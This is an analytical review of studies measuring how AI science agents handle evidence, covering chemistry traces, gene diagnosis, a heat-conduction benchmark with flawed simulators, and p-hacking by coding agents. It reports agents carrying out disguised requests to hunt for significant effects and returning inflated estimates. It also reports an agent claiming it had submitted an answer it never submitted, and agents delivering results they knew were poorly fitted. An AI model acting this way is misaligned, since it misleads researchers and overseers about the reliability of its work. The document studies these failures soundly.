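The graphs cover only the annotated runs, which Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* puts at 619 of the 25,000, or about 2.5%. All of them used ReAct, because only that scaffold makes the model write out its reasoning. The graphs therefore cannot show whether the patterns are the same under the other scaffold.

Each rate is a share of traces, and a trace counts as ignoring evidence if the agent left at least one result unused. If an agent has a 5.5% chance of overlooking each result, 68% of runs with 20 results will contain an overlooked one. Long runs therefore look worse on this measure, which may be why Sonnet 4.5, which solved the most tasks and tended to make the most tool calls, has the highest rate of ignored evidence. The annotation rules also label every tool output as evidence, with no exception for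 a message confirming that a file was saved.

The 26% is even easier to misread, because its denominator is all annotated traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) instead describes it as the share of cases in which agents revised their beliefs after refutation, and Science News words it similarly. An agent whose first guess was right had nothing to revise, and one building a catalyst model may never have needed a hypothesis.

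The appendix allows a rough correction because it also gives the share of traces in which a contradiction led to neither an update nor an alternative hypothesis. This was 23% for Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. If every trace with a contradiction shows this pattern, revision after refutation, or both, then at most 64% of Sonnet 4.5's traces (41% plus 23%) contained a contradiction. The model therefore revised a hypothesis in at least 64% of those traces (41/64). The same calculation gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for GPT-OSS-120B. The true rates could be lower, because some agents may have responded to a contradiction only by raising a competing hypothesis, which neither pattern includes. Still, the study's data do not support the statement by N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of its senior researchers, to Science News that the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the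 plan" when the evidence is clear.

### How far to trust the graphs

A language model annotated the traces, some of which it had produced itself. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with the model's labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another (92.6%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.07 between the experts, but it is uninformative when nearly every label gets the same verdict, as happened here.

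The more serious limitation is that the experts judged only the labels and links that the model had drawn. Most of the failures in the table are missing links, and checking existing links gives little information about how many the model overlooked. Its instructions were to omit a link whenever it was uncertain. It also read the traces in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss that the agent used a result much later.

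In one trace that the study presents as a case of fixed belief, GPT-4o tried to simulate silicon. It mistook a directory called SW for the file it needed, and the simulation failed. The graph contains six hypotheses and no update. But the agent later ran the simulation with a file inside that directory, so it had corrected its mistake in practice without stating a new hypothesis to replace the old one.

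Another example is more convincing. Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and obtained a list of 20 candidates with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂, one of which was correct. It said it would focus on the candidates with a methyl ester group, but the molecule it tried next has the formula C₁₆H₁₂O₂, so it cannot have been on the list.

The clearest failure is also Sonnet 4.5's. It proposed that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three, and the model wrote that the compound was therefore not an isopropyl ester. It then submitted the isopropyl ester anyway, on the grounds that simulations are approximate. This is an ad hoc rescue in Popper's sense, because simulations often get the position of a signal slightly wrong, but the number of hydrogen atoms follows from the structure itself.

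Human labels support the general picture. Domain experts labelled each step of 773 traces by Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, this time from both scaffolds. They recorded 1,465 instances of an agent repeating tool calls without using new information, and only 176 of an agent recognising a dead end and changing course. The agents did often check their work. The experts recorded 1,433 attempts to validate a result, compared with 276 places where a needed validation was missing.

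Written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces the answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, quoted in Science News, compares a reasoning model to someone on the phone with a fitness trainer who makes the noises of exercise without doing any. Conversely, a model might use a result without mentioning it. Evidence that avoids this problem has to come from what agents do and conclude.

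### Model, task or scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked what determines whether an agent succeeds. They first gave the three models multiple-choice questions about each domain, some testing knowledge and some reasoning, and estimated each model's ability on both. They then fitted a regression of the form

log-odds of success = baseline + a × knowledge + b × reasoning + scaffold + tool documentation + task

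in which the baseline and the weights a and b could differ for every combination of domain and difficulty level. The body of the paper attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to reasoning ability, 30.1% to the domain and its difficulty level, and 1.5% to the scaffold. The abstract credits the same 41.4% to the base model. An appendix gives a third version, with 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together.

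The abstract's wording is safer. With three models, the reasoning score takes only three values in each domain, so the regression cannot separate reasoning from anything else that ranks the models in the same order. Some of the difference between the models had little to do with reasoning, since GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed output, such as invalid tool arguments, in 41% of its traces, compared with 0.5% for Sonnet 4.5.

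The small share for the scaffold is also misleading. GPT-OSS-120B built none of the catalyst models correctly with ReAct and all of them with tool calling. In retrosynthesis, its success rate rose from 5% to 78%. The other two models changed much less and not always in the same direction. The regression has a single scaffold effect for all three models, so a large effect on one mostly averages out. A variance share also depends on how much the researchers vary each factor, and they used two simple scaffolds but three models of very different strength. They did not test two further scaffolds listed on the project page, LamaLab's *Corral*, one with a planner and one that has the model reflect on its own output. The study's conclusion that better scaffolds alone cannot repair the reasoning therefore goes beyond the data.

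### Continuing from a successful run

To test whether agents fail because they start badly, Ríos-García and colleagues gave them either the opening steps of an earlier successful run or all but its last one or two steps. The software reran each tool call in those steps, and the agent then continued as if the work were its own. Each condition had 15 trials per task, using tasks that agents had solved between 20% and 80% of the time.

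In the workflow domains, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. In ion analysis, spectroscopy and retrosynthesis, agents improved only when they received almost all of a successful run. Steps from failed runs lowered the success rate. With nearly all of a failed run in its history, an agent solved at most 12% of the ion analysis and spectroscopy tasks, but still succeeded at least 40% of the time in property prediction.

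The first steps of an ion analysis are mostly lookups and routine reactions, which would be much the same in a run that later fails. Near the end of a successful run, the history contains the decisive results and often the right hypothesis, so finishing it requires little reasoning. The failed runs are more revealing because they suggest that an agent seldom recovers from a wrong line of reasoning once it is in the history. But the last steps of a failed run may also have used up the sample or the budget, in which case even a good chemist could not have recovered.

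The study also reports that, in the hypothesis-driven domains, agents had less than a 10% chance of succeeding in four repeated trials in a row. This matters to anyone planning to rely on a single run, but it is not separate evidence of bad reasoning, because an agent that solves a task half the time has only a 6% chance of solving it four times in a row.

### When the contrary evidence is known to be there

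We can say that an agent should have changed its mind only if we know what its results implied. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* that audits of traces cannot locate the failure without this knowledge, and they built an environment that supplies it. Each of their 60 synthetic organisms has 20 genes in a hidden network and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent can raise, lower or block genes and observe three traits. It then names the fault and proposes a treatment. The gene names are invented, so a model cannot rely on memorised biology. The researchers know the network, so they can calculate what every experiment would show under every possible fault.

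Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. A treatment can compensate for a fault further along the network, so its success is a weak test of the diagnosis.

In 43 organisms, at least one wrong diagnosis fitted the initial symptoms and an available experiment could rule it out. Across seven models, agents ran such an experiment before committing to a diagnosis in 91% of sessions, but were right in only 30% of those. The graph study lacks this denominator. The measure is generous, though, because an experiment counts if it separates the true fault from a single alternative, even if several others remain. Finding such an experiment also takes little skill. Of the experiments agents chose, 24% qualified, compared with an expected 19% for random choices, so 15 random experiments would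 nearly always include one.

In one session, however, an agent suspected a gene called G008 and changed it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments and then diagnosed G008.

To find out which step fails, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same 43 experimental records, all but one from Opus 4.6, and varied how much help they provided. When the models were given the two competing causes and what each predicted for every experiment, they picked the right cause 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could find the decisive result and handle a contradiction correctly, but they had trouble working out what each hypothesis predicted. An agent that can't do this can't tell whether an experiment tests a hypothesis.

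The models were also poor at recognising uninformative results. When the two causes' predicted readings differed by less than the measurement noise, the likelihood ratio was about 1, and the correct answer was that the result was uninformative. Models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually chose the cause whose prediction was numerically closer to the result.

A lack of chemistry knowledge may also explain some of the ignored refutations in the chemistry tasks. GPT-4o answered only 25% of the knowledge questions on ion analysis correctly, about what guessing would score. An agent that doesn't know how silver chloride reacts with ammonia will not notice when that reaction refutes its hypothesis.

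Agents that had both raised and lowered the activity of the gene responsible identified it correctly in 71% of sessions, compared with 4% for agents that had changed it in only one direction. The first group did better for all seven models. Comparing opposite changes may make the cause easier to identify, but an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to change its activity in both directions.

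### Newer models

Takahara and Mizoguchi came closest to repeating the graph analysis on a newer model. They applied similar labels to an agent running on GPT-5.5, which had to explain why a computer model of atomic forces favours certain crystal structures. With an ordinary planning scaffold, 83% of the labelled steps were tests and none were belief updates. However, the study covered only three runs, and an update counted only if the agent stated a belief and then changed it. Updates appeared when the researchers gave the agent a registry of hypotheses, but this was partly because a registry call that changed a recorded probability counted as an update. *EvoSCM* (2026) cites the graph study as a reason to build scaffolds of this kind.

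Newer models seem to handle evidence well when they get it one piece at a time. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), every model on average became more confident in a hypothesis after a supporting result and less confident after a refuting one, although some overreacted. More reasoning can also help. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a newer Opus model diagnosed a flawed simulator far more often at high reasoning effort.

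The results are less encouraging over a whole task. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) edited the data behind biological questions and gave the edited versions to agents running on models such as Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. Harmless edits, such as renaming genes, changed the answers no more often than rerunning the same task did. When the edit removed the evidence for the correct answer, the Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They often noticed that the evidence was gone and gave the original answer anyway. Some may have known that answer from training, which would make it a reasonable belief about biology but not a conclusion from the data. Prior knowledge is a weaker justification when the edited data contradict the original answer, but the agents often kept their answer in those cases too.

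## Measuring with a simulator that is wrong

The agents in the chemistry and gene tasks could trust their instruments. In much of physics and engineering, however, measurements also depend on a model of the physical system. To measure a material's thermal conductivity, for example, an experimenter heats a sample, records temperatures and uses a model to work out which conductivity would produce them. If the model leaves something out, the answer will be wrong however careful the readings were. In *SciResearch-Eval* (November 2026), Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested whether agents notice such a flaw and what they do about it.

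### Heating a plate

At the start of a task, the agent receives temperature readings from a plate with a heater at its front face, and a simulator that predicts such readings from the plate's properties. The agent can design up to four more experiments, choosing how strongly and how long to heat the plate and where to put the thermometers. A fitting tool finds the property values that make the simulator best match the data. The agent then reports each property with a 95% range, predicts one measurement it has not seen, and writes its conclusions. Nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times.

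There are six families of tasks, each with its own trap, plus controls in which the simulator's physics is complete. The table shows coverage for three of the models. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the reported ranges, so it should be about 95% for well-calibrated 95% ranges.

| Task family | Trap | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous data | The first readings cannot separate the properties | 97% | 100% | 86% |
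| Numerical error | The simulator's settings are too coarse | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Missing physics | The simulator leaves out a physical effect | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Missing physics, with a warning | The same, but the prompt mentions that the model may be inadequate | 97% | 66% | 25% |
| Both errors | Coarse settings and a missing effect | 99% | 72% | 32% |
| Choice of simulators | The right one is on offer | 100% | 100% | 85% |
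| | None of those on offer is right | 96% | 30% | 26% |
| Controls | No missing physics | 99% | 100% | 88% |

The missing effect is always one of four: a glued joint inside the plate, heat radiating from the front, heat leaking out at the sides, or a conductivity that changes with temperature. Without the controls, an agent could do well by distrusting every simulator. A scripted strategy that always rejected the supplied model failed the controls.

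Current models handle ambiguous data and numerical errors well, and they pick the right simulator when it is available. They struggle when none of the tools includes the right physics. The warning made no consistent difference to the weaker Claude models. With the warning, Opus covered somewhat more of the true values, but Sonnet 5.5 covered fewer (56%, compared with 62% without it). The two families use different plates, so the comparison is only rough.

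### Why a near-perfect fit can be wrong

Suppose the plate consists of two pieces glued together. The glue resists the flow of heat, but the simulator treats the plate as one solid block. In the benchmark's illustration of this case, the simulated temperatures match the readings almost perfectly, and the fitted conductivity is 12% too low. Steady heat flow shows how this can happen. A plate of thickness L and conductivity k has a thermal resistance of L/k, and the joint adds some resistance R. A simulator without a joint can match the total only if

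L / k_fit = L / k + R

If the joint has 14% of the plate's resistance, k_fit is k/1.14, or about 0.88k. The agent measured the plate and the glue together but reported the result as a property of the plate alone.

Statisticians know this problem well. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates it with a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator predicts βx, where the true β is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). With effort between 0.1 and 4, a fit to 11 observations gave 0.562, with a standard error of 0.029. A fit to 91 observations gave 0.571, with a standard error of 0.012, and unlimited data would give exactly 0.565. More data therefore make the experimenter surer of a value that is 13% too low. In O'Hagan's terms, a measurement has three parts:

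reading = simulator(properties) + discrepancy + noise

Standard fitting software and the benchmark's fitting tool both leave out the discrepancy, so their ranges reflect only the noise. Adding an unknown discrepancy to the fit widens the range but does not identify the true value, because for every β, some discrepancy can be added to the simulator's output to match the data. This is a numerical version of the Duhem-Quine problem.

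To get further, the experimenter has to know something about the discrepancy, such as where it is small. Friction has little effect on the machine at low effort, so if effort never exceeds 2, unlimited data would give an estimate of 0.605, which is closer to the truth. But the signal is weaker in that range, and with 11 observations there, the standard error was more than twice as large.

### Scoring a range

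Coverage alone would be easy to game, since an agent could report enormous ranges. The benchmark's main measure is therefore the interval score, for which lower is better. It is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, both on a base-10 logarithmic scale. In the example that Weston and colleagues use, the true value is 0.70 and the agent reports 1.15 to 1.25:

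log(1.25/1.15) + 40 × log(1.15/0.70) = 0.036 + 8.624 = 8.66

Nearly all of this score is the penalty for missing. If the agent had extended the range down to 0.65, it would have scored only 0.28.

The factor of 40 means that an agent can expect its best score by reporting its range honestly. Moving one end of the range outwards by a small step adds one step to the penalty for width, but takes 40 steps off the penalty for missing if the true value lies beyond that end. The move improves the expected score as long as the agent thinks the true value has more than a 1 in 40 chance, or 2.5%, of lying beyond that end. The best range therefore leaves a 2.5% chance on each side, which makes it a 95% range. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe.

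Weston and colleagues also ran scripted strategies before testing any model, much like a positive control. On the first set of tasks, a script that fitted the supplied simulator to everything scored 1.54, while a sensible rule of thumb that didn't rely on the true physics scored 0.018. An agent could therefore use the tools to avoid many of the traps.

### Correct predictions and wrong properties

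The next table covers only the tasks with missing physics. A gentle experiment is one with at most half the original heating power. The last column shows how far the simulator's output was from the data the agent used for its final answer, as a multiple of the measurement noise.

| Model | Coverage | Named the missing effect | Ran a gentle experiment | Based answer on one dataset | Median misfit |
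|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 50% | 94% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 70% | 96% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 8% | 39% | 21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 42% | 56% | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 7% | 19% | 25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 17% | 4% | 27.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 14% | 31% | 28% | 14.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 30.1 |
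| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 0% | 28% | 1% | 21.4 |

Opus's best guesses were typically off by about 17%, but its ranges extended only about 8% to either side. Astra's guesses were off by about 0.2%, and its ranges were narrower.

All the agents also had to predict a hidden measurement, which resembles the kind of check Popper recommended. In every episode with missing physics, Astra and the four current Claude models predicted it within their stated range, including the many episodes in which they got the properties wrong. A correct prediction was therefore certain whether the reported properties were right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio between the two was 1. The prediction tested whether the fitted simulator could reproduce this kind of reading, but not whether the simulator's conductivity matched the plate's. Similarly, for O'Hagan's machine at an effort of 3, the line with the wrong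 slope of 0.565 predicts an output of 1.695, and the real output is 1.696.

The data did contain evidence that the simulator was incomplete. Weston and colleagues write that every model's fits looked excellent, yet Opus's typically missed the readings by 21 times the noise. When thermometers are very precise, a discrepancy too small to see on a graph can still be far too large to be chance. Comparing the misfit with the noise is a real test of the simulator, since a complete simulator would have passed. Opus's simulator usually failed this test, but Opus reported the properties anyway.

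### Experiments in which the flawed simulator is accurate

A practice task shows what the successful models did differently. The plate's conductivity was 0.70 at room temperature and rose as the plate got hotter, but the simulator used a constant value. The conductivity estimated from each experiment therefore depended on how much the plate was heated. Opus ran only experiments with strong heating and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, in which the plate stayed close to room temperature, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Their interval scores were about 2.66 for Opus and 0.025 for Astra. Opus had enough data to do better, since a straight line through its two fits, extended to zero heating, gives 0.71.

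Astra used the same approach for the other missing effects. It ran short experiments that ended before much heat could leak from the sides. For glued joints, it placed thermometers inside the plate, found where the temperature dropped too sharply, and measured the conductivity on either side of the drop. It then based its answer on a single dataset that the simulator could reproduce, rather than on a compromise between all the datasets. Fable did much the same and handled side losses, Astra's weakest point, better.

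The simulator remains wrong, but the agent looks for conditions where the error hardly matters and checks that the simulator fits there. This is a more useful response to a failed auxiliary assumption than just acknowledging the failure.

Even when the weaker Claude models named the missing effect, their ranges often missed the true value, while Astra's ranges stayed reliable even when it didn't name the cause. Sonnet 5.5 ran a gentle experiment in 48 episodes, but in 37 of them it based its final answer on data that the simulator did not fit, and its ranges included the true value in only 49% of those 37. Opus also stopped early, running an average of about two of the four experiments available. Older models in the laboratory-style runs often left evidence unused. Here a current model could find the flaw in its simulator, write it down in its conclusions and still report a number that depended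 on the simulator being right.

### Hints and extra reasoning

To find out whether the weaker models were unable to do better or only needed prompting, Weston and colleagues added one of three versions of a paragraph of advice to the prompts of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5. General advice on scientific practice, such as looking for patterns in what the fit leaves unexplained, raised Opus's coverage by five percentage points and had no detectable effect on the others. Advice to widen the ranges to allow for errors in the simulator had no detectable effect on any of the models. O'Hagan's analysis suggests that this is because an agent that does not know the size of the simulator's errors does not know how much to widen the ranges.

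The third hint described Astra's strategy outright, which was to find conditions in which the simulator is accurate, confirm that it fits, and use those data. The models followed it. Their interval scores improved by factors of 2.5 for Opus, 1.8 for Haiku and 1.6 for Sonnet. But coverage rose by only four points for Opus and seven for Haiku, and didn't rise for Sonnet, because the ranges shrank along with the errors. The hint nearly solved the tasks in which conductivity depended on temperature, where the strategy amounts to heating gently, and Opus's coverage rose from 73% to 98%. In the tasks with side losses, which require an argument about timing, Opus's coverage fell from 35% to 32%.

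Weston and colleagues wrote this hint after seeing how Astra behaved on the test tasks, so they preregistered a repeat on new tasks. Interval scores again improved for all three models, and coverage again barely changed.

More reasoning helped far more than advice did. A second preregistered experiment kept the prompt the same and changed only the reasoning setting.

| Opus 5.5 setting | Coverage | Named the effect | Based answer on one dataset | Ran a gentle experiment | Median tokens written |
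|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 62% | 35% | 39% | 8% | 3,500 |
| High | 76% | 65% | 72% | 21% | 5,100 |
| Extra high | 97% | 92% | 95% | 32% | 47,200 |
| Maximum | 93% | 93% | 99% | 18% | 75,700 |

At the maximum setting, Opus's interval score was 23 times better than at the default and no longer detectably worse than Astra's default score. Coverage dipped because Opus ran out of its token budget in 33 of 198 episodes and never submitted an answer, although in 16 of them it wrote that it had. Doubling the budget for those 33 episodes raised coverage to 99%.

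So Opus had an ability that it did not use by default, and nobody had to tell it the strategy. Its ability differed slightly from Astra's, though. At the maximum setting, Opus got better at judging which of its existing data to trust and at stating how uncertain those data left it. But it still rarely ran gentle experiments, for which the simulator would be accurate.

Fable did worse when it reasoned less. At its lowest setting, it wrote about as much as Opus does by default, its coverage fell to 80%, and it named the missing effect in 45% of episodes instead of 89%. But long reasoning does not guarantee good coverage. Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per episode and covered only 38% of the true values. Sonnet 4.5, Gemma and Muse did not detectably improve at their highest settings, though Sonnet 4.5 and Muse did not reason much longer at those settings.

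### Beyond heat conduction

All of this evidence comes from one physical problem with four missing effects and a budget of four experiments. Heat conduction is a textbook subject, and many other problems may not have a remedy as convenient as gentle heating. There is also no human baseline, so we don't know how often a physicist with the same tools would fall into the traps. The grading is debatable when conductivity varies with temperature. The benchmark counts the room-temperature value as correct, but an average over the temperatures in the experiment would be a defensible answer to some of the prompts.

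*LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) suggests that the problem is not limited to heat. Frochte and Schmidt asked agents to build simulators of devices, such as a motor with a load, from a description and measurements. The agents used Modelica, a language for assembling models from standard physical components. On four simulated devices, nine language models produced 58 failed runs. In 39 of these, the agent delivered a simulator that did not fit even the data it had been fitted to, with an error above the study's threshold of about 1.4 times the noise. In 23 of those 39, the agent reported a problem with the fit but delivered the simulator anyway. The two best agents, running on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all four tasks every time.

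Many of the failures came from an auxiliary assumption that the agents never tested. They received the input to each device as a series of samples, and some joined the samples with straight lines, which turns a sudden step into a gradual ramp. On two of the tasks, agents did this in 17 of the 22 runs with poor fits and in none of the 38 successful runs. No choice of mass or friction could correct for the distorted input. Across the four tasks, agents with poor fits often blamed the noise or the component library instead.

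Frochte and Schmidt then repeated three combinations of model and task that had often gone wrong. When the prompt stated a limit on the misfit, 13 of 24 runs succeeded, compared with none of nine under the original prompt. Even in the runs that failed with a stated limit, no agent described a fit above it as close to the noise in its report. The limit defined which results counted as failure, though it did not identify what was wrong.

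One simulator passed every comparison with data and still described an impossible machine. Qwen3.8 had built a battery-driven motor that matched all the measurements, including five experiments it had never seen. Over 20 seconds, the simulated motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. In a motor of this kind, one constant determines both the voltage that the motor generates as it turns and the torque that a given current produces. Qwen3.8 had fitted two separate constants. The current i follows the equation

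L × (rate of change of i) = U − R × i − k × speed

where U is the battery voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance and k the voltage constant. Multiplying all four by the same factor leaves the current unchanged, so measurements of current and speed cannot reveal that they are wrong. In this model, all four were too low by a factor of about 1.87. More data of the same kind would not have helped, but comparing the energy going in with the energy coming out exposed the mistake at once.

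*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) applies a similar separation to simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. Agents choose experiments, then submit a program that predicts motion and a written explanation. The benchmark grades the two separately.

### Correct answer, wrong mechanism

An explanation can be wrong even when the reported result is right. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, June 2026) examined 28 runs in which agents tried to tell muons from electrons by the light each gives off when passing through glacial ice. A muon leaves a long track, while an electron produces a compact shower of other particles. Agents could simulate both at distances of 10 to 25 metres from a detector, and had to find a pattern in the light's arrival times that distinguished them. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

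The main experiment ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of four prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each then run once per prompt. The table shows the number of runs in which the model reached a result that held up but defended it with an explanation that its own data contradicted.

| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five required steps, including self-criticism | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
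| The good measure and its physics supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Partly false background information | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

This makes 4 of 20 runs for Opus and 3 of 8 for the Gemini models. The conference abstract gives 4 of 8 for the Gemini models, apparently because it includes a run whose result was also wrong.

The Opus run with the partly false background shows the problem most clearly. The prompt suggested that light from muons should arrive over a longer period because it comes from a long track, and that electrons should produce more early light because their shower is compact. The second claim is false. The agent had to calculate both quantities at three distances, choose the best single measure and explain the physics. It found that the share of light arriving within a nanosecond was higher for muons than for electrons at all three distances: 0.365 against 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365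 against 0.200 at 20 metres, and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25 metres. It therefore rejected the false claim. All five Opus agents that received this prompt did the same.

But the agent then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure. It dismissed early light, saying the direction of the effect was unreliable, although it had measured the same direction at all three distances. It explained that the geometry of the long track gives muon light a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. If that were right, the difference between the particles should be largest close to the track. At 10 metres, however, the agent had measured nearly equal spreads of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

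The spread did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, so a grader who looked only at the results at those distances would have accepted the answer. Eulig pooled many runs and found that removing the latest 5% of photons in each event cuts the muon spread at 10 metres from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. The spread therefore depends mostly on a few late arrivals, not on the geometry that the agent described.

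The three open-ended cases involve a subtler mistake. The agents measured the share of light that arrived in the first part of each event's total duration, and found that at 10 metres this share was larger for electrons than for muons. They concluded that electron light arrives more sharply. But an electron event at that distance produced about eight times as many photons as a muon event, so it was more likely to include a very late one. A single late photon stretches the total duration, so most of the other photons then fall in the first part. None of the three agents tried a fixed window of one nanosecond, which shows more early light for muons in the same data.

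These counts show that the failure happens, but give only a rough idea of how often. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 44% for 4 of 20, and about 9% to 76% for 3 of 8. The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts, one of which gave the agent the answer. Self-criticism appears to have helped Opus, but 3 of 5 versus 0 of 5 could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Four of the five agents given the self-criticism prompt had also abandoned arrival times, so they had less opportunity to misexplain them. One person classified all the runs after the fact, and the models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which did best in the heating tasks.

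*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, a larger study, found a related gap between accuracy and use of the data by editing the data behind biological questions. On 18 questions, Claude agents were correct 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it. They answered correctly and also responded to both the removal and the reversal of the evidence in only 41% of cases. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless labels raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but familiar names seem to have led them to rely on what they already knew. This failure differs from a wrong physical explanation, but a grader who checks only the answer will miss it too.

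To catch wrong explanations, Eulig proposes using the agent's stated mechanism to predict which of two quantities should be larger under a neighbouring condition, then testing that prediction with a simulation. For the muon spread, the neighbouring condition is a distance of 10 metres, for which the agent already had data. The check caught four of the seven cases. The three open-ended ones needed a second check, which recalculates the result with the correct measure and so works only when somebody already knows that measure. Eulig designed both checks after finding the cases, so catching all seven does not show how well they would work on new ones. The first check can only reject a mechanism, since a wrong explanation may happen to predict the right direction at every distance tested.

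## Data analysis under pressure to find an effect

In the heat and muon tasks, nobody had asked the agents for a particular answer. People who analyse social or medical data often hope to find an effect, and a dataset with many variables gives them many places to look for one. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same vitamin D data and told them to find opposite conclusions, and each agent reported the conclusion it had been told to find. Later studies varied the request to test how much pressure it takes to get agents to do this.

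### Open and disguised requests

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four published studies that had found no effect or almost none. The agents were Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, and Codex, running on GPT-5.2-Codex. Each study used a different research design. The researchers framed each task in two ways, combined each framing with four levels of nudging, and ran every prompt ten times with each agent, for a total of 640 runs.

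Under neutral prompts, the agents gave consistent results. Ordinary or one-sided framing shifted the results modestly in this study and a similar one, according to *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). When openly asked for a significant result, the agents refused. But when the prompt presented the same search as a legitimate way of reporting uncertainty, they carried it out and returned inflated estimates.

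The disguise works partly because the request resembles good practice. An analyst who runs every defensible specification and reports the whole range of estimates shows readers how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, but reporting only the largest estimate misleads them. The code can be identical in both cases, so an agent has to consider how the results will be reported to tell them apart.

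The research design also affects how far a search can move an estimate. If a lottery decided who received a treatment, the treated and untreated groups already resemble each other, so adding or dropping control variables should hardly change the estimate for a given outcome. In an observational study, the control variables have to make the groups comparable, so different defensible sets of controls can give quite different estimates. But random assignment does not restrict the choice of outcome or subgroup, so a search can still move the estimate a lot in a randomised trial if nobody fixed those choices in advance.

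### How a search inflates false positives

*Big Little Lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) catalogues twelve p-hacking strategies and simulates their effects on false-positive rates. For example, an analyst can measure several outcomes and report the one that worked, try different control variables, remove outliers, or keep checking the result while collecting data. Twenty independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive, but the chance is usually lower with these strategies because most of them produce tests that share data. If the treated group happens to contain unusually healthy people, the treatment will look good on several measures of health and with several sets of controls.

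The next table gives the probability of at least one significant result when there is no effect, calculated for normally distributed test statistics and a threshold of 0.05. In the last column, the analyst repeats a single test at equal intervals as the data accumulate and stops at the first significant result.

| Number of tests | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 | One test, repeated as data accumulate |
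|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 13% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | 22% | 25% |

With a correlation of 0.8, twenty tests produce a false positive about as often as five independent tests, which is still more than four times the rate set by the significance threshold. Trying twenty sets of control variables for one outcome usually produces highly correlated tests, while trying twenty unrelated outcomes or separate subgroups produces nearly independent ones. An agent that can choose the outcome or subgroup can therefore raise the false-positive rate more, with the same number of tests, than one that can only choose the controls.

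The correlation also complicates the usual remedy of dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. Dividing keeps the overall false-positive rate close to 5% if the tests are independent, but if they are highly correlated, the threshold becomes too strict and the analysis misses real effects.

### Compelling findings in data without effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often current agents report false positives. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on any of the outcomes. They asked each agent for one compelling and defensible finding to motivate the team's next study, and encouraged it to discuss how exploratory the finding was. Each agent analysed about 100 such datasets.

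| Agent | Reported a significant finding | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 1.02 |

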